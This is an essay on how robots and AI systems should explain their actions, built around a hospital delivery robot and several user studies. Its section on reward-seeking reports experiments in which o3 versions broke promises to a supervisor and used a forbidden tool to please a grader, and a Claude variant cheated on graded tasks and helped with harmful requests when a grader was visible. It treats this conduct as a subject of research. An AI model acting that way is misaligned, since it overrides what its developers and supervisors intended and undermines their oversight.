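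$R^T$ is the robot's total reward when it finishes the task. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. With a total reward of 1 and a Q-value of 0.621, the logarithm is −0.207. Half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897, or 89.7%. Other pairs in the survey do not follow from the formula. For example, a Q-value of 0.744 would give 93.6%, but the robot's answer gave 95.8%. Cruz and colleagues also used a method that estimates the probability from a record of past attempts, which may account for some of the differences.

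A percentage from this formula adds no information to the Q-value. For the move to the right, the two answers gave the same estimate in different units, yet non-experts much preferred the percentage. Its familiarity must have helped, but only the probability answers mentioned the robot's goal of reaching the table. The study therefore cannot separate a liking for percentages from the preference other researchers have found for explanations that state a purpose.

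Cruz and colleagues compared each set of ratings with 5, the middle of the scale, and found that Q-value answers scored reliably below it and probability answers reliably above it in all eight situations. They did not test the two kinds of answer against each other. This hardly matters for non-experts, whose ratings of the two differed by more than five points. But the 22 experts' ratings differed by only one point, so they may have had no real preference.

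A bare Q-value is also a weak baseline. One answer was "I moved to the east because it has a Q-value of -0.411", and the negative number could seem like a reason not to move. Non-experts rated Q-value answers a little more useful when the robot gave a number for both actions (2.50) than when it gave only one (1.38), though these answers were about different moves. A fairer test would have the robot explain what a Q-value is and what it was trying to reach. Participants also rated only usefulness and never had to predict the robot's next move or work alongside it.

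The probability of success would not have helped the nurse much either. The hospital robot delivers the medicine whichever corridor it takes, so the true probability is 100% for both. If an engineer applied the formula to 4.8 and 4.0, with the 10 points for delivery as the total, she would get 84% and 80%, and the nurse would wrongly conclude that the medicine sometimes fails to arrive. The formula makes more sense for tasks where nearly all the reward comes from finishing.

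### Splitting the reward into parts

An explanation based on reward can be much better than "it maximised my reward". *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposes that designers split the reward into parts that mean something to people and that the system learn a separate Q-value for each part. In the paper's example, a car in a racing game swerves. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and a single Q-value cannot show which.

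The Q-values for the parts add up to the overall Q-value. To explain why the robot preferred action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, it subtracts one set from the other, part by part:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s, a_1) - Q_c(s, a_2)$$

In the hospital, with the cleaner at work, the long corridor loses 3 points on time and gains 3.8 on safety, and delivery makes no difference. With the beds in the way, it gains 1 point on time and loses 0.2 on safety. The overall advantage is 0.8 on both afternoons, but the robot can now tell the nurse "it was slower but safer" for the first and "it was quicker" for the second.

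A reward may have many more parts than this. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a program for the computer game Dota 2 whose reward combined more than ten. To keep the explanation short, they look for the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. They then add the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why each of those advantages was needed. For the hospital robot, 3.8 points of safety outweigh 3 points of time, so the robot would mention safety as the advantage and time as the drawback. If the long corridor also had a smoother floor worth 0.3 points, the robot would not mention the floor.

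The system has to keep the parts consistent as it learns them, which an earlier method did not do. That method calculated each part's Q-value as if the system would from then on do whatever was best for that part alone. In the hospital example, the time value would be based on the robot hurrying and the safety value on it moving slowly, but the robot couldn't do both on the same journey.

Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent by this method in a small grid game. It stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The Q-values for the parts of the reward showed that it did this because its estimate for gold included gold it would never fetch. Their own method calculates the Q-values for every part on the assumption that the agent will take the action with the best total. They proved that these Q-values settle on the correct values if the agent can store them in a table.

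The parts of the reward can also reveal that the expected reason is wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined them for an agent landing a simulated rocket and found that the crash penalty had hardly any influence. The agent's choices came almost entirely from "shaping rewards", small extra points that designers add to guide learning, here for flying slowly and getting closer to the landing pad. Most listeners would have accepted that the agent fired its engine near the ground to avoid crashing, but that explanation would have been false.

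These demonstrations were for specialists, but in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on 124 non-experts, who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the parts of the reward, some saw maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent reliably better than those who saw neither.

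In two later user studies, Septon and colleagues combined the parts of the reward with a summary of how the agent behaved at important moments (*Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Both helped participants, but the parts of the reward were generally more useful for working out the agent's priorities.

One would expect people to learn the robot's priorities from the parts, and those priorities are worth knowing. Once the nurse hears that the robot gave up three minutes for safety, she can object that this drug is urgent. Her objection would be reasonable, because the short corridor would have the higher Q-value if the penalty for each minute of delay were more than about 1.27 points instead of 1.

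She still does not learn about the mopping. The 3.8 points for safety could come from a cleaner, a patient on crutches or a map entry that should have been deleted ten minutes ago, so she cannot tell the robot that the corridor is clear. The reward can also be split this way only if designers wrote it as a sum of parts, which rules out systems that learned from a single overall score for each task.

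### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The hospital robot chooses the corridor with the higher Q-value, so when it reports those values it is at least reporting how it chose. Many trained systems work differently. "Policy gradient" methods, a common family of training methods, directly adjust the numbers that make up the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The trained policy can then choose an action without estimating reward. If such a system says it acted to maximise its reward, it is making a claim about what it pursues, and that claim may be false.

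Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that "it maximised my reward" would usually be a false answer. Many people at the time expected that a very capable system trained on reward would come to want reward. In Turner's example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. When the reward arrives, the AI has been processing information about rubbish and how to grab it, so training strengthens those processes. Training cannot strengthen a desire for the button to be pressed, because that desire played no part in the AI's choice of actions.

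Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an AI gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making that their main aim. On this view, reward is part of the background to a system's reasons, like the robot's training in crowded buildings.

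A well-known experiment supports the point that an agent can learn to pursue something that merely goes along with reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and learned to run to the right. If somebody moves the coin and the agent runs past it, "to maximise my reward" is the wrong explanation.

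*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces the effect in a very simple policy. The researchers gave some actions a trait that did not affect their scores. The trait became more common during training when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no action displayed the trait at the start, training could not increase it, which is Turner's point about the button.

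Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods that use no model of the environment, and said he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. That gap turned out to matter, because a language model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a motive to seek reward, which the rubbish-collecting AI never had.

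In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and his co-authors from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for that motive in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. During a run like this, an automated grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers intended. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

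The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used training because the model might have disbelieved the same information in a prompt or taken it for a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

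The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader therefore strongly affected its behaviour, and the effect grew with training. In a check on short programming tasks, the method also correctly identified whom each of three other models had learned to please.

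In another test, a late version received a request for a random odd number alongside a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should please the grader and returned 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but it shows what a true explanation based on reward would be. If the user asks "why 4?", the correct answer is that 4 would score well.

Varied training may make this more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. A habit of grabbing rubbish earns reward in one task, while finding out what the grader wants and doing it earns reward in nearly all of them. The toy model in *Physics of RL*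 leads to the same hypothesis, and Turner allowed for this possibility in 2022.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, goes further and argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores. The evidence is more mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reward training. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reward training need not produce a model that pursues reward.

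A single model may also pursue reward in some situations and not in others. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It would help with such requests, though, when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. "Because it would score well" might therefore correctly explain only some of this model's actions.

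None of these experiments involved a delivery robot, and Højmark and colleagues say that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested, mostly programming. But even for a system that does pursue reward, "it maximised my reward" is a poor explanation. A better one is "I chose an even number because a note said the grader rewards even numbers", which gives both the system's goal and the information it acted on. The user can then delete the note and ask again.

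## What makes an answer acceptable to the person who asked

A robot can give a true reason for its action and still not give a useful answer. Suppose a nurse asks a robot why it took the long corridor, and it replies, "I had medicine to bring to the ward." The nurse already knew about the medicine, and the short corridor leads to the ward too, so the answer doesn't help her. Whether an answer is acceptable depends largely on what the person asking expected, what they already know, and what they are willing to believe from a robot.

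### The alternative the asker had in mind

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. This is Miller's main finding from the social sciences in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Philosophers call the alternative that did not happen the "foil", and the asker often leaves it unsaid. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door, and somebody explains that she was hot. This is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one for someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is just as much a reason to do that.

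A good answer therefore cites something that made the difference between what the robot did and the foil. The nurse's question could have several foils:

| What the nurse expected instead | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| The short corridor | "Someone was mopping the short one." | "I had medicine to deliver." |
| Waiting for the cleaner to finish | "Most of the floor was still to do." | "Someone was mopping the short one." |
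| The same route as yesterday | "Nobody was mopping yesterday." | "The long corridor is safe." |
| The route the other robot took today | "It came through before the mopping began." | "I avoid people." |

When a nurse asks a robot why it took the long route, it might answer, "Someone was mopping the short one." That answers her question if she wonders why the robot didn't take the short route, but not if she wonders why it didn't wait, because the mopping was a reason to wait as well as a reason to take the detour.

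A foil makes the robot's job easier because the answer to a contrastive question only has to give the difference between the two cases, as the philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Miller follows here, pointed out. A program can explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider" by saying that the animal has six legs, even though not every six-legged animal is a beetle. Similarly, the hospital robot can leave out its battery, map and speed limit, which were the same for both corridors.

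The robot has to guess the foil, which is the alternative the person has in mind. If it interprets "why the long corridor?" as "why that and not anything else?", it has to list every cause. Miller suggests that a machine could infer the foil from what would have been normal in the situation, or from where the person is looking or pointing. The guess is easy if the robot takes the short corridor on most days. When the guess is harder, the robot can ask, "Do you mean why I didn't wait?"

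Some philosophers doubt that every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people who are merely curious may want to know how something came about, with no alternative in mind. A visitor who has never seen a delivery robot might ask out of this kind of curiosity, and would be happy with a longer explanation than the nurse has time for.

### Choosing what to leave out

Even with the right foil, many causes remain. The robot took the long corridor because of the cleaner, the penalty its designers set for collisions, the width of the corridor and the cleaning rota. Miller reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number and treat those as the explanation. The answer "Someone was mopping" fits this habit better than one that adds the corridor's two-metre width, the robot's 80-centimetre safety margin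 and Monday's rota change, even if all those details are true.

He also found that a probability explains less than a cause. A nurse who is told "There was a 20% risk of a collision" will still wonder why the risk was so high, and the answer is the mopping. This is consistent with the survey in which non-experts much preferred a robot's chance of success to its Q-value, because a cause wasn't one of the options in that survey.

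In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed a more general set of standards, called maxims, that people in a conversation expect one another to follow. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner). Grice was writing about conversation between people, but his maxims are easy to apply to robots' explanations.

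Grice's more important point for robots is that listeners assume the speaker is following the maxims and draw conclusions from that. If the robot says "the long corridor was clear", the nurse will conclude that the short one was not. If it says "my battery was at 80%", she will assume that the battery had something to do with the detour. An irrelevant fact can therefore mislead her even though it is true, which is a stronger reason to keep answers short than saving time.

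Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot. In one scenario, the user tells the robot to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. For each surprising action, participants rated the usefulness of six explanations on a scale from 1 to 5.

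| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The facts that mattered to this action | 4.38 |
| The same facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of the robot's intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal only | 1.59 |
| The action only | 1.53 |

The very low score for the goal makes sense, because the user had just given the robot that goal. Saying too little was clearly worse than saying too much. It is less certain that saying too much lowered the ratings at all, because Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for them, and 0.32 points is a small difference in a group of 33.

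An algorithm can pick out the facts that matter for an explanation. Each of the robot's plans has conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it, and a plan can be part of a larger plan. The algorithm collects the conditions from the current plan and the larger plans above it, then looks ahead for the next action that will change one of those conditions. It reports the conditions and the steps up to that action. In a kitchen example, it finds the belief that the dishwasher is closed and the coming action of opening it, so the robot can explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going to open it.

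This works well when the robot is about to remove the obstacle, but the hospital robot goes around it, and none of its next steps will stop the mopping. If the algorithm finds no action that changes a condition, it reports all the remaining steps of the plan, so the nurse might have to listen to every turn on the way to the ward. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm in a simulated household but did not ask anyone to rate its explanations.

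### What the listener knows and what she asks next

Grice's "as much as the exchange requires" depends on who is listening. "Someone was mopping" tells nothing new to a nurse who has just walked past the cleaner. She needs to hear "the gap beside the cleaner was too narrow for me". A colleague who has been on the ward all afternoon needs to hear about the mopping first.

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, argue that a robot needs more than a profile of each user, because what a person understands changes while she is listening. They describe explaining as something that two people do together. The explainer watches for signs of understanding ("monitoring") and adjusts the help accordingly ("scaffolding"). The listener guides the explanation by nodding, frowning or asking something else. On this view, nobody can fully specify beforehand what needs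 explaining. Even if the robot knows that a nurse has ten years' experience and prefers short answers, she may discover what puzzles her only after hearing the first one.

Suppose the robot says "someone was mopping" and the nurse replies that the cleaners always leave room to pass. Her reply shows what information she is missing, so the robot can add that the gap was 60 centimetres and it needs 80. Repeating its first sentence or reading out its full record of the journey would not address her objection.

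Miller gives a longer example, an invented conversation between a user and a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. The user asks why the program labelled an animal a spider instead of a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs. She asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it cites the pictures it learned from. She objects that an octopus also has eight legs, and the program answers that it only classifies arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Each reply is short because she can ask for more. The program must keep track of what it has already told her, which MYCIN, the medical program from the 1970s, failed to do.

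Rohlfing and colleagues offer a framework, not an experiment, so their paper does not establish how much a robot's explanations improve when people can question it. They note that a shallow explanation sometimes succeeds where an elaborate one fails. A robot on a busy ward would do well to give a one-sentence explanation and then wait to see whether the nurse stays for more.

### Why the manual is usually the wrong answer

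"Please see the manual" does badly by all these standards. Suppose the manual contains the rule "the robot avoids corridors in which it detects a person". The same rule applied yesterday, when the robot came the short way, so the rule alone doesn't explain why today was different. The nurse would also have to search perhaps 200 pages and select the relevant rule herself. The manual would help with a follow-up question only if its writers had anticipated it.

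The problem is that a manual describes a type of machine, while the nurse is asking about one act in one situation. Miller similarly distinguishes everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened from explanations of general relationships, as in science. Rohlfing and colleagues criticise the assumptions that an accurate, complete description of a system is enough for people to understand it and that readers are interchangeable. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher quoted in Penn State's *To explain or not?*, makes the same complaint about apps that explain their algorithms in the fine print of a user agreement. He says many studies have found that such explanations don't work well, and that companies treat them like disclaimers.

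Referring someone to the manual is the right answer when the question applies to every robot of that model. If a nurse asks "why do you stop at every door?", the robot can say that all robots of its model do this and tell her where to read about it. It can answer questions about how to open its drawer or what the amber light means in the same way. An engineer investigating a collision needs the manual as well as the logs, because she has to compare what the robot did with what it was supposed to do.

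A robot can give shorter answers about particular actions when the person asking already knows how it generally behaves. "Someone was mopping" is enough to explain a detour only to a nurse who knows that the robot keeps away from people, which she could have learned from a manual or a training session. If the robot has kept no record of its choice, answering "I have no record of why I did that, but the manual lists the reasons this model takes detours" is better than inventing a reason.

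### Enough of a reason, and believable from a robot

An answer can address the right foil in a few relevant words and still make people suspicious. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (human-robot interaction), studied this with an offer of a cookie. Phantom costs are the hidden risks and bad motives that people imagine when an offer seems too generous.

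Researchers recruited 321 Americans and analysed the answers of 292. Each person read a short scene, with a picture, in which a stranger offers a cookie during a walk. The stranger was either a human or the humanoid robot Nao, and explained that the cookies were left over from eating with friends. In half the scenes, the stranger also offered to pay $2 if the person ate the cookie. Participants decided whether to eat it, rated the stranger's intentions, and then rated how plausible it was that such a stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. The average plausibility rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.45 for the human and 2.75 for the robot.

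People who found the explanation less plausible suspected worse intentions, trusted the stranger less and were less likely to accept the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues separate plausibility from what they call sufficiency. A reason is sufficient if it is good enough to justify the offer, and having cookies left over is a weak reason for paying someone $2 to eat one, whoever gives it. A reason is plausible if this particular speaker could have had it.

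The hospital robot's explanation could fail because the reason is too weak or because it is implausible coming from a robot. "There was a paper towel on the floor of the short corridor" is believable, but it hardly justifies bringing medicine three minutes late. "I was tired of the short corridor" might be acceptable from a human porter on a quiet afternoon, but from a robot it sounds like a joke or a cover story. "Someone was mopping" is a good enough reason, and it is plausible as long as the nurse thinks the robot can recognise mopping.

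The difference between 5.45 and 2.75 is well supported because the researchers randomly assigned people to the human or the robot. The link between plausibility and suspicion is less certain. Lebrun and colleagues did not vary plausibility directly, and they measured it with a single question, which participants answered after rating the stranger's intentions. People who already distrusted the robot may therefore have rated its story as less plausible.

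Plausibility is also different from truth. Suppose the robot correctly detects a wet floor from a distance. A nurse who doesn't know it has a sensor for this may doubt the answer "The floor was wet," so the robot should add how it knew. A plausible but false answer is a worse problem because nothing about it would prompt her to check.

### Two kinds of "if"

Findings appear to conflict on counterfactual answers, which take the form "if things had been different". *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) found that people judged them more helpful than "because" answers. In the driving study, raters scored counterfactual answers below answers that named a purpose.

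It helps to distinguish two sentences that the hospital robot could say:

- "If nobody had been mopping, I would have taken the short corridor."
- "If I had taken the short corridor, I might have hit someone."

The sentence about the mopping describes a case where the cause was absent. The sentence about hitting someone describes a case where the robot acted differently, and from the likely result the nurse learns what the robot was trying to avoid. In the driving study, Gyevnar and colleagues asked only for the first kind.

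Celar and Byrne also used the cause-absent kind, for example "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units". People liked these sentences in one study and rated them lower in the other, so the distinction alone cannot explain why the results differ. What the machine was doing probably explains the rest. Celar and Byrne's programs, one for drink-driving and a fictional one for the safety of chemicals, sorted cases by fixed features, and people can learn from a cause-absent sentence which feature would change the verdict. People are more likely to think that a car has an aim, and a sentence that removes the pedestrians also removes the car's purpose in stopping. The studies also used different comparisons. Celar and Byrne compared "if" with "because" sentences about the same feature, and none of their explanations gave a purpose.

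Neither study tested whether people prefer counterfactual explanations ("if I had acted otherwise") from a machine that acts, but there is some indirect evidence that they would find them useful. Celar and Byrne ran four experiments in which people read 16 of a program's decisions with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then judged 16 new cases. In one experiment, 173 participants had to decide whether they themselves would drive or handle a chemical. Counterfactuals brought their decisions closer to the program's correct ones overall, but only because they helped with good verdicts, such as "under the limit". For bad verdicts, "because" explanations worked better. In both cases, the better explanation was the one that mentioned the bad outcome. A robot that says "If I had taken the short corridor, I might have hit someone" also mentions a bad outcome, though findings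 from a drink-driving app may not apply to a robot in a hospital.

A sentence about what the robot would do if the cause were absent is still useful. The nurse learns from it that the robot will use the short corridor once the cleaner has gone, so she can predict when the next delivery will arrive.

### When to explain

A robot that explained every action would annoy people, so it needs a way to decide when to explain. In the kitchen survey, Wang and colleagues asked participants how surprised they were by each action and whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Taken at face value, the published figures imply that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with about 89% of those in the middle of the scale. The 33 participants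 gave 120 answers, and the analysis appears to treat these as independent, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

Their second algorithm turns this finding into a rule. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions that the user expects to come next. Whenever its next action is not in the set, the robot explains the action and adds it to the set. The robot can keep separate sets for different users, since a night nurse may never have seen actions that a day nurse sees every afternoon.

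In the hospital, the nurse expects "leave the pharmacy" to be followed by "enter the short corridor". The first time the robot enters the long corridor instead, it explains that someone is mopping and records the new pair of actions. The next week, porters leave a row of beds in the short corridor and the robot takes the long one again. It says nothing because it has already recorded that pair, although the nurse hasn't heard about the beds. The rule of explaining only new pairs would work better if the robot also recorded the reason it gave and explained itself again whenever the reason changed.

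Good surprises may need explaining too. Penn State describes a 2026 study in which 227 single people used a fake dating site. The site told them that it normally produced five "top picks" and then gave them two, five or ten. People who got five trusted the system without any explanation. A simple explanation increased trust among those who got ten, but those who got two needed a more detailed one. It seems reasonable that a delivery robot should also give more explanation for a late delivery than for an early one, although a dating site touches on people's self-esteem in a way that a delivery robot doesn't.

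If a robot can tell that it is about to fail, it can explain before the failure. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reactive or Proactive?* with videos in which something went wrong as a robot tried to pick up a screw and place it in a tray. One version of the robot said only "I could not complete my task". Another waited until an action failed and then named the action. A third kept checking the assumptions behind its plan, for instance that the tray was within reach. As soon as an assumption proved false, it said which one and what it would be unable to do.

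Each of 186 participants watched three videos, one of each version, and chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly:

| What had gone wrong | No reason given | Reason given after failing | Reason given before failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw container was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the container | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

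The early explanations did best, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred them, but they also contained more information. A robot that says the tray is too far away gives the cause of the failure, while one that says it could not place the screw gives only the step that failed. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of speaking early from the benefit of giving the real cause. The ratings of timing also seem to reflect content. In both versions where the robot spoke after the failure, it spoke at the same point, yet participants rated the timing as more appropriate when it gave a reason (4.35 out of 7 against 3.76).

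The empty container shows how a true answer can mislead. The version of the robot that spoke after failing said "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". Of the participants who heard this, 52% wrongly concluded that the container held screws the robot had failed to see, compared with 5% of those who heard no reason. Grice's maxims suggest that people expected the robot, like a cooperative speaker, to say there were no screws if that was the problem.

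### Liking, trust and understanding

Studies so far have measured different things. Some measured whether people found an explanation useful or helpful, which shows how much they liked it. Some measured how far people trusted the robot. Others tested understanding by having people predict what a system would do or work out what had gone wrong. One of these measures can rise while another falls. For example, "I did not see the cleaner and nearly hit him" is an excellent answer, but it ought to make the nurse trust the robot less.

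People can find an explanation more helpful without understanding the system any better. When 177 people in Celar and Byrne's experiments had to predict a program's decisions, those who had read counterfactuals found them more helpful but predicted no better than those who had read "because" sentences. Confidence is also a poor measure of understanding. LeMasurier and colleagues asked participants how confident they were about the cause of a robot's failure. Even when the robot had given no reason, their confidence averaged 5.21 out of 7, although many of them were wrong.

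Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) found, in *A tale of two explanations*, that a robot does not necessarily earn more trust by explaining itself in words. They trained a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps, some of which it had to push or pinch while twisting. They then showed 150 people, in five groups, a video of the robot succeeding and another of it failing. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw live displays of the steps the robot was planning, the forces on its gripper, or both. The last group read a short written summary after each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

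Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Afterwards, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| What people saw with the videos | Trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48.1% |
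| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Display of forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Display of planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The text explanation did not increase trust, but people who read it predicted the robot's actions better than those who got no explanation (p = 0.036). Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. It is better seen as a measure of understanding, because someone who correctly predicts that a robot will drop a bottle has no reason to trust it with the bottle.

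All these differences need some caution because the paper reports no correction for making ten pairwise comparisons among five groups. With the simplest correction, which requires p below 0.005, none of the differences in trust would remain significant. The only differences that would are in prediction, where people who saw the planned steps, alone or with the forces, did better than people who saw nothing extra.

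The experiment also provides little evidence about spoken reasons. Participants read the text on a screen after the action, whereas the displays ran during it. An example in the paper lists the robot's key actions as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times, but gives no reason for them. In the hospital, this would be like telling the nurse "I turned left twice". LeMasurier and colleagues come closer to testing spoken reasons. Their participants' average trust rating was 3.66 out of 7 when the robot gave no reason, 4.08 when it gave one after the failure, and 4.47 when it gave one before. The robot still failed in every video, so the participants were partly crediting it for noticing the problem.

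Listeners don't always need to trust a robot more. Miller observes that when an explanation is meant to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing one may sometimes work better than the true cause. He notes that the machine's goal then differs from that of the person, who wants to understand the decision. A manufacturer that tests its robot's answers only by asking customers how much they trust the robot could favor persuasive answers over true ones. A better test would check whether listeners trust the robot more when it is right than when it is wrong.

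Questionnaires may also miss changes in trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised a robot while doing another task, which let the researchers measure trust from behaviour. An explanation affected trust at first, but after several trials, people who had received one trusted the robot no more than those who had not. Their survey answers did not show this change. A nurse who sees the robot every day will probably end up judging it by whether the medicine arrives, however well it explained its first detour.

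## The difference between explaining an action and justifying it

A nurse may understand why the robot was late and still think it did the wrong thing. To explain an action is to say what produced it, while to justify it is to give reasons for thinking it was right, or at least permitted. The two are easy to confuse because one sentence often does both. If the robot says, "Someone was mopping the short corridor and I did not want to hit them," it tells the nurse why it took the detour and also gives her a decent reason to accept it.

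An explanation can be true without justifying the action. Suppose a hospital robot takes a detour because its map shows someone in the short corridor. If the map is out of date, "my map showed someone in the short corridor" is a true explanation of a bad choice. It is also possible to justify an action without explaining it. Suppose the hospital had closed the short corridor to robots that afternoon and nobody had told the robot. The closure justifies the detour, but the robot would have gone the same way without it. If the robot mentioned the closure afterwards, it would be giving a good reason for the detour that played no part in its choice.

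### Cause, purpose and social rules

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that people can demand that a robot working among them explain what caused its action, what the action was for, and which social rules the robot took into account.

An explanation of what caused an action covers the robot's internal processing and the model of its surroundings it acted on. This matters most when something goes wrong. A robot that drops a cup may have lost its grip, or it may have wrongly registered an instruction from the user to let go. People would judge the two cases differently, and an engineer would repair different parts.

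An answer about purpose also lets people know what to expect next. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a hospital robot in a busy hallway may need to say little more than "This is for the fourth floor". People can then guess that it is heading for the lift, and staff can tell it that the third floor needs the delivery first.

Social rules, or norms, are shared expectations about how to behave, such as not blocking a doorway. In one of the paper's examples, a robot with a low battery stays still because a child is standing in front of its charging station. Someone who knows only that the robot was trying to recharge will think it has failed. The behaviour makes sense once they learn the norm that the robot must not risk hitting a child.

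People may ask a robot for the cause of its action, the purpose of the action, or the rule it followed. These requests overlap, because a rule that guided the robot is also one of the causes of what it did. They differ mainly in what the listener can do with the answer. She can use a cause to correct the robot, a purpose to plan around it, and a rule to judge whether it behaved acceptably.

On this account, even an answer that cites a rule is an explanation. Arnold and colleagues say its purpose is to describe accurately why the action occurred, not to clear the robot of blame. They worry that designers who aim for justifications could build robots that rationalise whatever they do. If the hospital robot says "I must keep 80 centimetres away from people", it reports a rule that shaped its route. It is up to the hospital to decide whether 80 centimetres is sensible, or whether an urgent drug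 delivery should override the rule.

### Two incidents on the street

Arnold and colleagues discuss two incidents from 2019 in which a robot offered no useful explanation. One involved a Knightscope patrol robot that police in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, were trying out in a park. It had the word "POLICE" on its body and an emergency alert button. Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, which draws on reporting by NBC News, reports that when a fight broke out in the car park, a bystander, Cogo Guebara, pressed the button several times. The robot asked her to step aside and continued along its programmed path, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean.

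According to Gizmodo, the button did not yet connect to the police, and calls went to Knightscope instead. In February 2020, Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* stated that the public could use the button to reach police dispatchers immediately. The company may have changed the connection by then.

The other incident took place in Pittsburgh. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a food-delivery robot on the kerb ramp she needed. According to her account, excerpted by NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She got onto the pavement by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which could have left her stuck halfway up. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019)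 reports that the university paused its trial of the robots less than two hours after she posted about the incident.

Going by these accounts, the robots could have met the three demands roughly as follows:

| Demand | Patrol robot: "Why won't you call the police?" | Delivery robot: "Why are you blocking the ramp?" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "My button calls the company that made me, and pressing it does not change my route." | "My map marks this spot as a place to wait." |
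| Purpose | "I am patrolling this path and reminding people not to litter." | "I am delivering food and need to cross the street." |
| Social rules | "I must stay on the paved path. I have no rule about emergencies." | "I have no rule about keeping ramps clear." |

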